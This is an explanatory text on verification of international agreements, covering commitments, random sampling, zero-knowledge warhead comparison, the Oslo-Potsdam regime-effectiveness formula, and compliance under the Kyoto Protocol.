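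Another option is a trusted intermediary, who sees the secret and reports only the conclusion, though a human intermediary will remember the secret. OPCW inspectors have this role, and no citizen of either the accusing or the accused state may join a challenge inspection team. Outside reviewers do something similar when they read passages that AI companies redact from their published risk assessments.

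Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that computer code could do better, because both sides can read every line beforehand and confirm that it keeps only the agreed result. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated such code on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration relied on hardware designed to keep computations secret, which Harack thinks is probably good enough for commercial secrets but might not withstand an attack by the United States or China. For the most sensitive cases, he suggests a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee.

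Inspectors can also use an instrument built to return only yes or no. Under managed access, for example, they test for listed chemicals without learning what else is in the sample. The two sides must agree on the questions in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. An inspector who can freely choose ten questions about a number, such as whether it is above 512, can find its exact value among 1,024 possibilities.

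The instrument will also miss anything the question doesn't cover. Novichok nerve agents were not on the treaty's lists until the OPCW's members added them in 2019, a year after someone used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. They already counted as chemical weapons, because the treaty covers any toxic chemical used for a prohibited purpose. But before the change, a test that checked only for listed chemicals would have returned "no" for a container full of Novichok.

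### Sealed commitments and random samples

A sealed commitment lets a company commit to the contents of a record on a given date without revealing them yet. The company combines the record with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. It gives the inspector only the string. In practice, the inspector can't work out the record from the string, and the company can't find a different record that produces the same string.

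Months later, the inspector may ask to see the record. The company hands it over with the random number, and the inspector runs the formula again. If the strings match, the record is the one the company had at the start. Without the random number, an inspector who knew that the record was a whole number from 1 to 1,000 could guess it by running all thousand through the formula to find the match.

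The commitment shows only that nobody has since changed the record. If the company entered a false figure on the first day, the strings will still match a year later. For computing records, Harack proposes that the hardware produce the commitments while it runs, so that the owner has less chance to falsify them. Inspectors could then check the underlying data inside the shared data centre.

Commitments are especially useful with random sampling. A company can commit to all its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose. If there are N records, of which D are false, and the inspector opens n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

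P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every record in the sample is genuine. With 20 false records among 1,000 and a sample of 100, it is 980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 881/901, or about 12 percent. So the inspector has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false record, and the other 900 stay sealed. (The IAEA's formula for containers is a close approximation to this one, rearranged to give the sample size.)

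| False records among 1,000 | Chance of finding one in a sample of 100 | In a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

The chance of finding a false record depends much more on the size of the sample than on the share of the records it covers. If there were 10,000 records and 2 percent were still false, a sample of 100 would find at least one false record 87 percent of the time, while exposing only 1 percent of the records.

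As with the IAEA's containers, a single violation is the hardest to find. If one of a site's 40 buildings contains an illegal laboratory, inspectors who enter ten at random have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. They may also need independent evidence, such as a customer's invoice, to recognise a false record.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear warheads are among the hardest cases. If two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads, each will want to check that the other is not handing over dummies, but neither will let a foreign inspector study a real one. One proposal is a measuring device that shows only a green or red light. The difficulty is agreeing on who builds it. The host might worry that the device secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector might worry that it always shows green.

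In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the secret never appears in the measurement. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their method, the statement is that two objects are the same.

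The method starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector chose it at random from deployed missiles. If the host shone a beam of neutrons through it, more would get through the thin parts than the thick ones, and detectors on the far side would record an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with a count that cancels out the image.

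Suppose that the agreed total is 1,000. The host knows that 700 neutrons will reach the detector behind a thin part of the reference warhead and 200 will reach the one behind a thick part, so it preloads the first detector with 300 counts and the second with 800. After the exposure, every detector reads 1,000. The inspector sees a blank image and learns nothing about the design.

A cheating host could prepare detectors to suit a dummy. If the dummy lets 500 neutrons through at the thin spot, a preload of 500 would again produce a total of 1,000. To guard against this, the host presents two supposedly identical sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the doctored set ends up behind the reference warhead, the detector at the thin spot reads 1,200 instead of 1,000, and the inspector knows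 something is wrong. The host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten rounds.

Neutron counts also vary randomly. An average count of 700 typically varies by about 26, and one of 200 by about 14. If the preloads were exact, an inspector could compare how much the counts varied at each position over many rounds and gradually reconstruct the image. The host therefore gives the preloads the same kind of random variation. The total of a preload averaging 300 and an exposure averaging 700 then varies by about 32, as does the total of 800 and 200, so the inspector can't reconstruct the image from the variation either.

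Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a working version, which they described in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). Their detectors held tiny droplets of superheated liquid in a gel. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a bubble, which stays in place until somebody counts it. The detectors have no electronics, so neither side needs to worry about hidden circuits. The researchers used arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. The bubble counts were the same, apart from random variation, when two arrangements matched, and detectably different when they did not.

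This demonstrated the principle on simple objects without nuclear material. A real inspection would be harder. If the host placed a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the image would no longer cancel and might reveal part of the design. If the reference warhead were a dummy, every other dummy of the same kind would also pass.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military strategy, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Inspections would reassure the country carrying them out but also give it a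 chance to spy on the other, and each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

The access needed to check whether a state is complying can also show a rival where to attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this dilemma helps explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas a missile silo is large, stays put and has only one purpose.

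A hypothetical example shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections might have mattered. Suppose that seismometers recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and that one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 3 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would give them a 7 percent chance. If better seismometers could rule out 90 of the earthquakes, those chances would rise to 30 and 70 percent. Three inspections with the better instruments would therefore be far more likely to find the test than seven without them, and would expose fewer Soviet sites.

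With the same method, more assurance means more exposure, because each extra visit or opened record reveals something. A better method can improve this tradeoff. In the neutron test for warheads, extra rounds make the inspector more confident and, if the host is honest and careful, reveal nothing more. But the test only works on an object placed in front of the detectors. It can't show whether the host has another warhead in a cave, and searching for one would expose many other things. The secrecy problem is probably hardest to solve for undeclared sites, which were also the problem in Syria.

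The article in War on the Rocks further objects that better analysis also helps spies. Compliance data that look harmless on their own may reveal much more when combined with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with the methods available in twenty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids inspectors to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant, but the host has to trust them to discard it.

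## Judging an agreement by what would have happened without it, 1993–2012

In the 1990s, scholars disagreed about what it would prove if inspectors got all the access they needed and found every party within its limit. Some took high compliance as a sign that treaties work and that governments can rely mostly on persuasion and help. Others replied that the governments might have promised very little. To measure how much an agreement had achieved, political scientists in Oslo and Potsdam developed a formula that compares actual performance with estimates of what would have happened without the agreement and of the best result the countries could have reached together.

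### What compliance proves

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that states generally keep their agreements, and called this an assumption because they thought nobody could verify it. The lawyer Louis Henkin had written that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time", but Chayes and Chayes knew of no evidence for this and doubted that anyone could gather it. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. They thought the opposite view, that states keep their word only when it suits them, was just as untestable.

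Chayes and Chayes preferred the first assumption for three reasons: busy officials tend to follow an existing rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it, a treaty reflects the interests of the governments that negotiated it, and most officials feel bound by law. When a state did fall short, they usually blamed vague wording in the treaty, a government without the means to carry it out, or an economy that needed time to change. Several of the Montreal Protocol cases fit these explanations, such as Zambia's double counting and Mali's half-working import licences. Chayes and Chayes saw little use for sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organise.

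Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but doubted that this showed enforcement was unimportant. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Governments choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music, so a low rate of violations is little evidence of how they would cope with a more demanding treaty.

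In their account, a treaty's difficulty comes from its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated this with a model of two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and could agree on equal cuts. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each country gains by cheating, and the longer the other must threaten to withdraw its own cuts in response. A country can support a 5 percent cut by threatening to withdraw for only two periods, but even a threat to withdraw permanently can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

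Their real examples came largely from arms control. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. The second agreement allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the early 1920s was much more ambitious, and several of them cheated on it. Two American aircraft carriers limited to 33,000 tons each weighed closer to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. Vague wording or a lack of means can hardly explain these violations.

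This evidence supports the argument, but it is thin. Depth is measured from a counterfactual baseline, and Downs and colleagues admitted that their way of estimating it was crude. They also hesitated to count the large nuclear cuts agreed around 1990 as deep cooperation without enforcement, because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles no longer existed. That may be right, but it makes their claim hard to refute, since they can explain away a deep treaty that works. They also cited economists who thought the Montreal Protocol had merely written down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Even if that was true of the 1987 text, the parties have since added more chemicals and tighter limits, which fits Chayes and Chayes's earlier argument that a loose first agreement can lead to something more serious.

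The two sides disagreed less than their argument suggests. Chayes and Chayes knew about the whaling quotas, but still thought compliance might be a fair first approximation of effectiveness. The other side seems right on this point, given how easy those quotas were to meet. Many scholars then stopped studying compliance altogether. Putnam (2019) calls this an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour.

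### The Oslo-Potsdam formula

Arild Underdal, of the University of Oslo, had separated two questions that people often confuse: whether an agreement changed anything, and whether it solved the problem. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, combined them in a single score. (A regime here is an agreement together with its rules and institutions.) For a quantity that the parties want to reduce, the formula is

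E = (NR − AP) / (NR − CO)

NR is the no-regime counterfactual, the level that would have occurred without the agreement. AP is actual performance, and CO is the collective optimum, the level a perfect agreement would have produced. The top of the fraction is the improvement the agreement achieved, and the bottom is the improvement that was possible. If emissions would have been 100 without the agreement, are 70 with it and would have been 40 under a perfect one, the agreement has delivered 30 of a possible 60, and the score is 0.5.

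Now suppose that emissions would have been only 80 without the agreement. The agreement then reduced emissions by 10 out of a possible 40, so the score falls to 0.25 even though no measured figure has changed.

| Without the agreement | Actual | Optimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 70 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 70 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 70 | 40 | −0.50 |
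| 100 | 70 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 70 | 55 | 0.67 |

The score is meant to run from 0 to 1, but it can fall outside that range. It is negative if emissions are higher than they would have been without the agreement, and above 1 if a country cuts emissions below the optimal level.

Helm and Sprinz left the treaty's own limit out of the formula because the parties set it themselves, so treating it as the optimum would give a perfect score to any country that met an easy target. Broader treaty goals have the same weakness and are often vague. Helm and Sprinz also considered using the level at which pollution stops doing significant harm, but reaching that level can cost more than it is worth. They instead chose the level at which the countries' combined costs of cutting pollution and suffering its damage are lowest.

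### Estimating the three terms for acid rain

Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to two European agreements against acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount that crossed their borders by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required its parties to limit their nitrogen oxide emissions to the 1987 level by the end of 1994.

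Data on actual performance came from Europe's joint monitoring programme. To estimate the counterfactual, research teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities. They asked what percentage cut the government would have made without the agreement. One long-standing specialist also answered this question for every country, and where the answers differed, the researchers took the average. For nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's answers.

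They worked out the optimum from the counterfactual. A government acting alone should keep cutting until the next tonne costs as much to remove as the harm it would do at home. In an ideal agreement, it would count the harm done abroad too. In simplified form:

Acting alone: cost of the next tonne in country i = dᵢ × tᵢᵢ

Collective optimum: cost of the next tonne in country i = the sum of dⱼ × tᵢⱼ over all countries j

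Here dⱼ is the harm from one more tonne landing in country j, and tᵢⱼ is the share of country i's emissions that lands there. Nobody had reliable figures for the harm, so the researchers inferred them from the experts' answers. Suppose half of a country's sulphur falls at home and half on a neighbour, and the experts say the government, acting alone, would have cut emissions until removing the next tonne cost $500. Since only half of each tonne emitted lands at home, the government is behaving as if a tonne landing there did $1,000 of harm. If a tonne does the same harm next door, the country should keep cutting until removing the next tonne costs $1,000.

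The real calculation is more complicated, because each extra tonne does more harm where more pollution is already falling. So if its neighbours cut their emissions, a country has less reason to cut its own. The researchers therefore had to solve the equations for all the countries together.

| | Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut without the agreement | 41% | 11% |
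| Actual cut | 49% | 14% |
| Optimal cut | 62% | 21% |
| Score | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Score if harm per tonne is constant | 0.24 | 0.11 |

These figures are cuts, so both subtractions in the formula change sign and the score stays the same. Sulphur emissions fell by 49 percent across the region, far more than the 30 percent in the protocol. But the experts thought that governments would have cut them by 41 percent anyway, which leaves only 8 percentage points attributable to the agreement. The rounded sulphur figures give a score of 0.38. If the optimum stays at 62 percent, an expert estimate of 37 percent would raise the score to 0.48, and one of 45 percent would lower it to 0.24. An error of four points seems quite possible when experts have to estimate what would have happened over thirteen years without a treaty.

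The scores for single countries are stranger:

| Sulphur dioxide | Cut without the agreement | Actual cut | Optimal cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 30% | 31% | 73% | 0.01 |
| United Kingdom | 29% | 35% | 71% | 0.14 |
| Germany | 54% | 58% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Portugal | 20% rise | 13% rise | 8% rise | 0.59 |
| Switzerland | 55% | 71% | 56% | 1 (capped) |

Bulgaria cut its emissions enough to meet a 30 percent target, but it would have made almost all of those cuts anyway. Portugal's emissions rose, yet it scored higher than Germany, because the experts had expected a bigger rise and the optimum allowed a rise of 8 percent. Switzerland is one of eight countries, out of 25, that cut more than the optimum required. Several of these countries receive much of their pollution from abroad, so under the optimum their neighbours would have made more of the cuts. Without the cap on scores,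 Switzerland's would be about 16, because the possible improvement was only about one percentage point.

Yugoslavia also received the maximum score. Its estimated cut without the agreement was zero and its actual cut was 54 percent, so the entire fall counted as an effect of the agreement. By 1993 the country had broken up in war, which must have closed some factories. Helm and Sprinz advised caution about very high scores in central and eastern Europe, though mainly because their model may have overestimated what cuts there cost. They said the experts had allowed for the decline of industry after 1989.

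The way they inferred harm creates another problem. If a government cares little about pollution, the experts will expect it to cut little, and the researchers will then infer that pollution does little harm there. *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes* (Sprinz and Helm, 1999), which extends the method to problems such as climate change, makes this explicit by multiplying each country's damage by a political weight. If a country's politicians ignore the problem altogether, the weight is zero, and the damage to that country is left out of the calculation of the optimum. This may be a reasonable guide to what governments would agree to, but it is an odd way to define the best possible outcome for the people living there.

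### Young's objections and the reply

Young (2001), in *Inferences and Indices*, criticised both of the formula's reference points. In theory, Helm and Sprinz treat the counterfactual as a Nash equilibrium, where no government can do better by changing only its own policy. Young pointed out that there may be several such equilibria, with no way to tell which would have occurred. He also considered the equilibrium a worst case that exaggerates what the agreement achieved, because it assumes governments would not cooperate without the agreement. Population, technology and economic growth also change emissions, whatever governments negotiate.

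He called the collective optimum "an essentially contested concept". Economists would set it by balancing costs against benefits, while others would prefer a threshold below which nature suffers no serious harm. Whichever standard is used, a score based on emissions leaves out side effects and who pays. An agreement could score well but do more harm than good overall, or score badly even though governments had learned a lot from it.

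Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, conceded that a game can have several equilibria and that no model includes every relevant factor. They rejected the charge of using a worst case, arguing that the acid rain experts knew how much governments had cooperated before the agreement and so didn't assume a world without cooperation. They defended the optimum by arguing that any judgement of success needs some standard, and that researchers who prefer a different one can put it into the same formula.

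Hovi and colleagues also suggested other ways to estimate the counterfactual. Researchers could simulate each government's decisions, or start from the situation before the agreement and work out which later changes the agreement caused. They could also separate the agreement's effect statistically from other influences, as economists later tried to do for the Kyoto Protocol. Hovi and colleagues wanted teams to apply several methods to the same case and see whether the results matched, and they didn't recommend one method over the others.

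They also argued that a poor estimate of the counterfactual can still support a good comparison. Suppose the true counterfactual is 100 and the optimum 40, and emissions fall from 70 to 60 after the parties tighten an agreement. The true score rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If researchers wrongly put the counterfactual at 80 both times, they get 0.25 and then 0.5, which exaggerates the improvement but gets its direction right.

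This works only if the error is about the same each time. It is less convincing for comparisons between agreements, where different experts judge different industries. A second agreement with the same true counterfactual and optimum, but actual emissions of 65, should score 0.58, more than the first agreement's original 0.5. If its experts put the counterfactual at 80 while the first agreement's experts correctly put it at 100, the second agreement scores 0.38 and appears worse.

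Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, thought the revised approach had solved neither problem, and he rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. His opponents replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that their formula was imperfect rather than fundamentally flawed. They added that most rival methods show only whether an agreement made a difference, not how much of the problem remains.

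Young's doubts seem justified for any single score given to two decimal places. The nitrogen oxide score is based on one specialist's guesses, and it falls by almost two thirds when the assumption about harm changes. But both sides accepted that agreements can have an effect, and disagreed about how to measure it. Young later worked with Underdal to compare two large research projects, and *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) concluded that environmental regimes clearly make a difference.

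### Which years to count

The acid rain scores describe one target year. In *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, Grundig (2012) accepted that the formula can give an unbiased result for a single date, but objected to using that result to describe what an agreement had achieved over its whole life.

For example, suppose two countries would each have emitted 100 units a year without an agreement, and the optimum is 40. The first cuts to 70 at once and stays there for ten years. The second does nothing for nine years and cuts to 70 in the tenth. Both score 0.5 in the final year. Over the whole decade, however, the first avoids 300 of a possible 600 units and still scores 0.5, while the second avoids only 30 and scores 0.05.

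Grundig proposed measuring over the entire time an agreement is in operation, and also counting the benefits lost while governments negotiated. If the first country's agreement took five years to negotiate, and the country emitted 100 units in each of those years, it avoided 300 units out of a possible 900, and its score drops to 0.33. His third amendment was to include later harm, such as the future warming from today's emissions. Researchers then have to decide how much a future loss counts compared with a present one, and economists disagree about that.

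The right period depends on the problem. For a pollutant that builds up in the environment, the total over the years matters more than the level in the final year. A single year may be enough if the pollution clears quickly and people mainly want to know whether it is under control now.

### Why a score can't prove a violation

A government that has met its target can use the formula to ask whether the target was worth having. The sulphur figures suggest that Europe could have gained from cutting another 13 points, which would support a stricter protocol. Researchers can also use it to track one agreement over time or to look for features that successful agreements share, as long as they show how much the scores change under other plausible estimates.

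A party's score does not show whether it broke a rule. The United Kingdom scored only 0.14 for sulphur, but it had not signed the Helsinki Protocol and so could not have violated it. A party can also exceed its limit and still score well. Country A, from the example at the start, had a limit of 90, emitted 95 and would have emitted 130 according to the forecast. If the optimum was 80, it scores 0.7.

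Suppose A's government offered this score as its defence. A rival could reply that A would have emitted only 100 without the agreement, which reduces the score to 0.25. Neither side could prove its figure, and every party struggling to comply would have a reason to find experts who thought its emissions would otherwise have been much higher. The two sides could also argue about whether A really emitted 95, but inspectors can investigate that.

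The counterfactual is more useful once everyone accepts that a party has exceeded its limit. Chayes and Chayes thought the other parties should consider whether a state lacked the means to comply or chose not to. A government that emitted 35 units less than forecast but still exceeded its limit by 5 probably tried to comply, and may need money or more time. It would have a stronger claim to either than a government that exceeded its limit by the same amount and had done nothing.

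## National emission caps under the Kyoto Protocol, 1997–2015

In December 1997, governments agreed in Kyoto to binding caps on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries, including Russia and the former communist states of eastern Europe. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, and its first caps covered the years 2008 to 2012. To judge compliance, officials compared each country's emissions over those five years with the permits it held. They did not estimate what the country would have emitted without the protocol. Every country that stayed in the agreement complied. Economists' later estimates of how much the protocol lowered emissions range from nothing to about a tenth.

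### Caps and permits

Three numbers determined a country's cap:

Cap = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5 years

If a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target 8 percent below that, its cap was 460 million tonnes for the whole five-year period. It received 460 million permits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another gas. According to the *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount*, a guide from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), this starting amount was fixed once the secretariat had recorded it. Countries in the ozone treaty, by contrast, can apply for a new baseline years later.

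| Target, relative to the base year | Countries |
|---|---|
| −8% | European Union, Switzerland, most of eastern Europe |
| −7% | United States (never ratified) |
| −6% | Canada, Japan, Poland, Hungary |
| 0 | Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand |
| +1% | Norway |
| +8% | Australia |
| +10% | Iceland |

The base year was usually 1990, but Poland and Bulgaria used 1988, Romania 1989, Slovenia 1986 and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987. A country whose land and forests had been a net source of emissions in 1990 could add its emissions from deforestation to the base-year figure. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that this raised Australia's figure by 31.6 percent. Australia's target allowed a further 8 percent, so its cap was about 42 percent above its 1990 emissions from everything except land. A provision for small countries with one very large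 industrial project let Iceland leave out 14 percent of its emissions.

Countries could trade permits, which raised the buyer's cap and lowered the seller's. They could also earn permits for forest growth or buy credits from emission-cutting projects abroad. A central electronic log checked every transfer. Each country had to keep a minimum reserve of permits so that it couldn't sell those it would need. The 15 countries then in the European Union divided a joint cap among themselves, and all of them counted as compliant if the group met it.

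For the final test of compliance, governments submitted their 2012 inventories in 2014. After the last review, they had 100 days to buy any permits they still lacked. Each government then had to "retire" at least one permit for every tonne it had emitted. The secretariat published almost all of the final accounts in August 2016, as UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the first commitment period* (2016) shows, and Ukraine's a year later.

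### Reviewing the inventories

Officials calculate most of a national emissions inventory by multiplying quantities such as coal burned or cattle kept by an emission factor, so a wrong factor or a forgotten source can shift the total without anybody lying. Teams of outside experts reviewed each country's inventory every year, usually from their desks, and visited the country at least once during the period.

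If a team found a gap or a poor method, the government first had a chance to fix it. If the government did not fix it, the team calculated its own figure, called an adjustment, which was deliberately unfavourable to the country. Adjustments always raised the estimate of emissions for 2008 to 2012 and lowered the estimate for the base year, which shrank the cap. For example, if a country's landfills might have emitted either 4 or 6 million tonnes a year, a team would lean towards 6 for 2009 but towards 4 for 1990. A government that disagreed could take the matter to the protocol's Compliance Committee.

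Kyoto's way of handling missing data seems better than the ozone treaty's, under which the parties declare a violation and wait for the figure. A government with poor records could expect to lower its emissions count by improving them, so it had little to gain from leaving a source unreported.

A country also lost the right to trade permits if its adjustments exceeded 7 percent of its reported emissions in one year, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20. It could also lose that right by submitting its inventory over six weeks late or omitting a source that made up 7 percent of its emissions. This was a serious threat to a country with billions of permits to sell, such as Ukraine. Ukraine's inventory had been incomplete for several years when the committee suspended its transfers in late 2011. The suspension ended in 2012.

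The penalty for exceeding the cap was weaker. The committee would deduct 1.3 tonnes from the country's next cap for every tonne of excess, require a plan for returning to compliance and bar the country from selling permits. An excess of 10 million tonnes would reduce the next cap by 13 million. But governments hadn't yet negotiated the next caps, so a country expecting a deduction could hold out for a looser one or refuse to accept any. Morel and Shishlov add that the parties never adopted the amendment the penalty required. The committee also couldn't open a case unless a review team or another party raised one.

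### Company secrets in a national total

Detailed inventories can reveal trade secrets. Suppose a country has one nitric acid plant, which emits 5 kg of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. If the inventory lists 1,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide from nitric acid, a competitor can work out that the plant made 200,000 tonnes of acid.

Under the UNFCCC guidelines, governments should report emissions in the finest detail possible but may aggregate some figures to protect business and military information. The government in this example could merge the plant's emissions with those of other chemical works. This would not change the national total, which is all the compliance test needs, but a reviewer who saw only the merged figure could not tell whether 5 kg was the right factor.

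Governments therefore agreed in 2003 on rules for letting reviewers see data that the public cannot. Under UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information*, a government can designate data as confidential and have the secretariat aggregate them before anyone else receives them, or it can choose to give reviewers access. UNFCCC's *Procedures for handling of confidential information* describes the agreement that reviewers must sign and adds that the rules for reviews under the Paris Agreement are based on the same code. Secretariat staff remain bound by UN standards of conduct after they leave. As in the chemical weapons inspections, the system relies on a trusted intermediary, but here the government has more say over what the intermediary sees.

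### Permits for emissions that had already disappeared

Factory closures after the Soviet collapse greatly affected the Kyoto caps. Morel and Shishlov estimate that yearly emissions in the former communist countries fell by 2.22 billion tonnes between their base years and 1997. The base-year figures were still broadly correct as a record of 1990, but they no longer reflected these countries' economies by the time they were multiplied by target percentages to set the caps.

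Over five years, the difference comes to about 11 billion permits, usually called "hot air", for emissions that had stopped before the protocol was signed. *Hot air in the EU* (2015), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, gives a similar total. Ukraine alone had a surplus of 2.6 billion tonnes. Its target was to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions in 2008 to 2010 were 58 percent lower. Poland and some of its neighbours had picked base years from before the collapse, so the collapse did not lower their caps.

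The negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it. The countries concerned might also not have joined without it. After the United States pulled out, the protocol could take effect only if Russia ratified it, and Russia had little reason to accept a cap that required cuts. If the negotiators had used 1997 as the baseline for the former communist countries, the overall target for the participating countries would have been a cut of 22.5 percent instead of 4 percent.

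Buyers bought only a small part of the surplus. According to Kuriyama's *京都議定書第一約束期間における京都メカニズムクレジットの定量分析*, a Japanese analysis of the trade, hot air made up 13 percent, or about 700 million, of the 5.4 billion permits and credits that capped countries acquired from abroad. Some buyers worried that their money would not reduce emissions. Japan bought permits from the Czech Republic, Estonia and Ukraine under schemes that required the sellers to spend the money on cutting emissions. Estonia sold 72.6 million permits to various buyers for €388 million, a little over €5 each.

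The unsold permits were a bigger problem for the next period, because governments could save them. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) puts the number left over at 14.1 billion, including permits saved by countries that had beaten their targets for other reasons.

In 2012, governments meeting in Doha let countries keep their old permits but restricted their use and sale. They also limited each new cap to the country's average emissions in 2008 to 2010. Ukraine had offered to keep its emissions 24 percent below their 1990 level until 2020, which would have allowed it to emit 81 percent more than it recently had. The Doha rule changed that limit to 58 percent below the 1990 level. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected. The Doha amendment had not entered into force by December 2019.

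### Who complied in 2008–2012

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final emissions data to assess the 36 countries that took part throughout. Twenty-seven emitted no more than they had promised. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) emitted more, but complied by using permits or credits from elsewhere. Their combined excess was about 1 percent of the emissions that the protocol capped.

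Japan was the largest of the nine. By the end of 2013 it had bought 226 million permits from other countries and held 172 million project credits. Germany did not need foreign permits or credits to meet its cap, but it acquired even more than Japan, mostly because its power companies had to meet obligations under the European Union's emissions trading system. Morel and Shishlov found that Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia got within their caps only because of land-use rules.

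Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their caps allowed. Shishlov and colleagues put the contribution of hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year and that of the land-use rules at 0.4 billion. The group would still have met its overall target if only one of these had been absent, but without both it would have missed by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year, before counting any project credits from developing countries.

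The recession also made the caps easier to meet. Yearly emissions in developed countries, including the United States and Canada, fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. Because the caps were fixed, the participating countries' share of that fall counted towards compliance. Emissions from international flights and shipping didn't count, though they rose by 52 percent in the participating countries between 1990 and 2012.

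Canada is the only country that would clearly have missed its target. It had promised a 6 percent cut and ended up 728 million permits short. In late 2011 its government announced that it would leave the protocol, as the text allowed, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the period ended. The government said that staying would have cost 14 billion dollars, which implies a price of about 19 dollars a permit. By 2014, credits were selling for around 10 cents, and Morel and Shishlov put the minimum cost of compliance at 70 to 80 million dollars. Ministers could not have known in 2011 how far prices would fall, and such a large purchase would have raised prices somewhat, but Canada could have waited until 2015 to buy. It could also have stayed in, bought nothing and taken the penalty. This was a deduction of about 950 million tonnes from its cap for a second period, and Canada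 did not intend to accept a second cap.

The protocol's record of full compliance excludes the United States, which never joined, and Canada, which left. These two countries had the largest gaps to close.

### Building a synthetic country

In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr published one of the first statistical estimates of the protocol's effect. This and two related studies found that countries with binding targets emitted 7 to 10 percent less carbon dioxide, on average, than they would have without them. The 2012 study also found signs that those countries imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, so the effect on global emissions was probably smaller.

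These studies used versions of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries with caps to the change in countries without them. If emissions rise by 2 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the caps is a reduction of 8 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the caps. If emissions in the uncapped countries had already been growing 6 points faster over a similar period before the protocol, the estimated reduction would be only 2 points.

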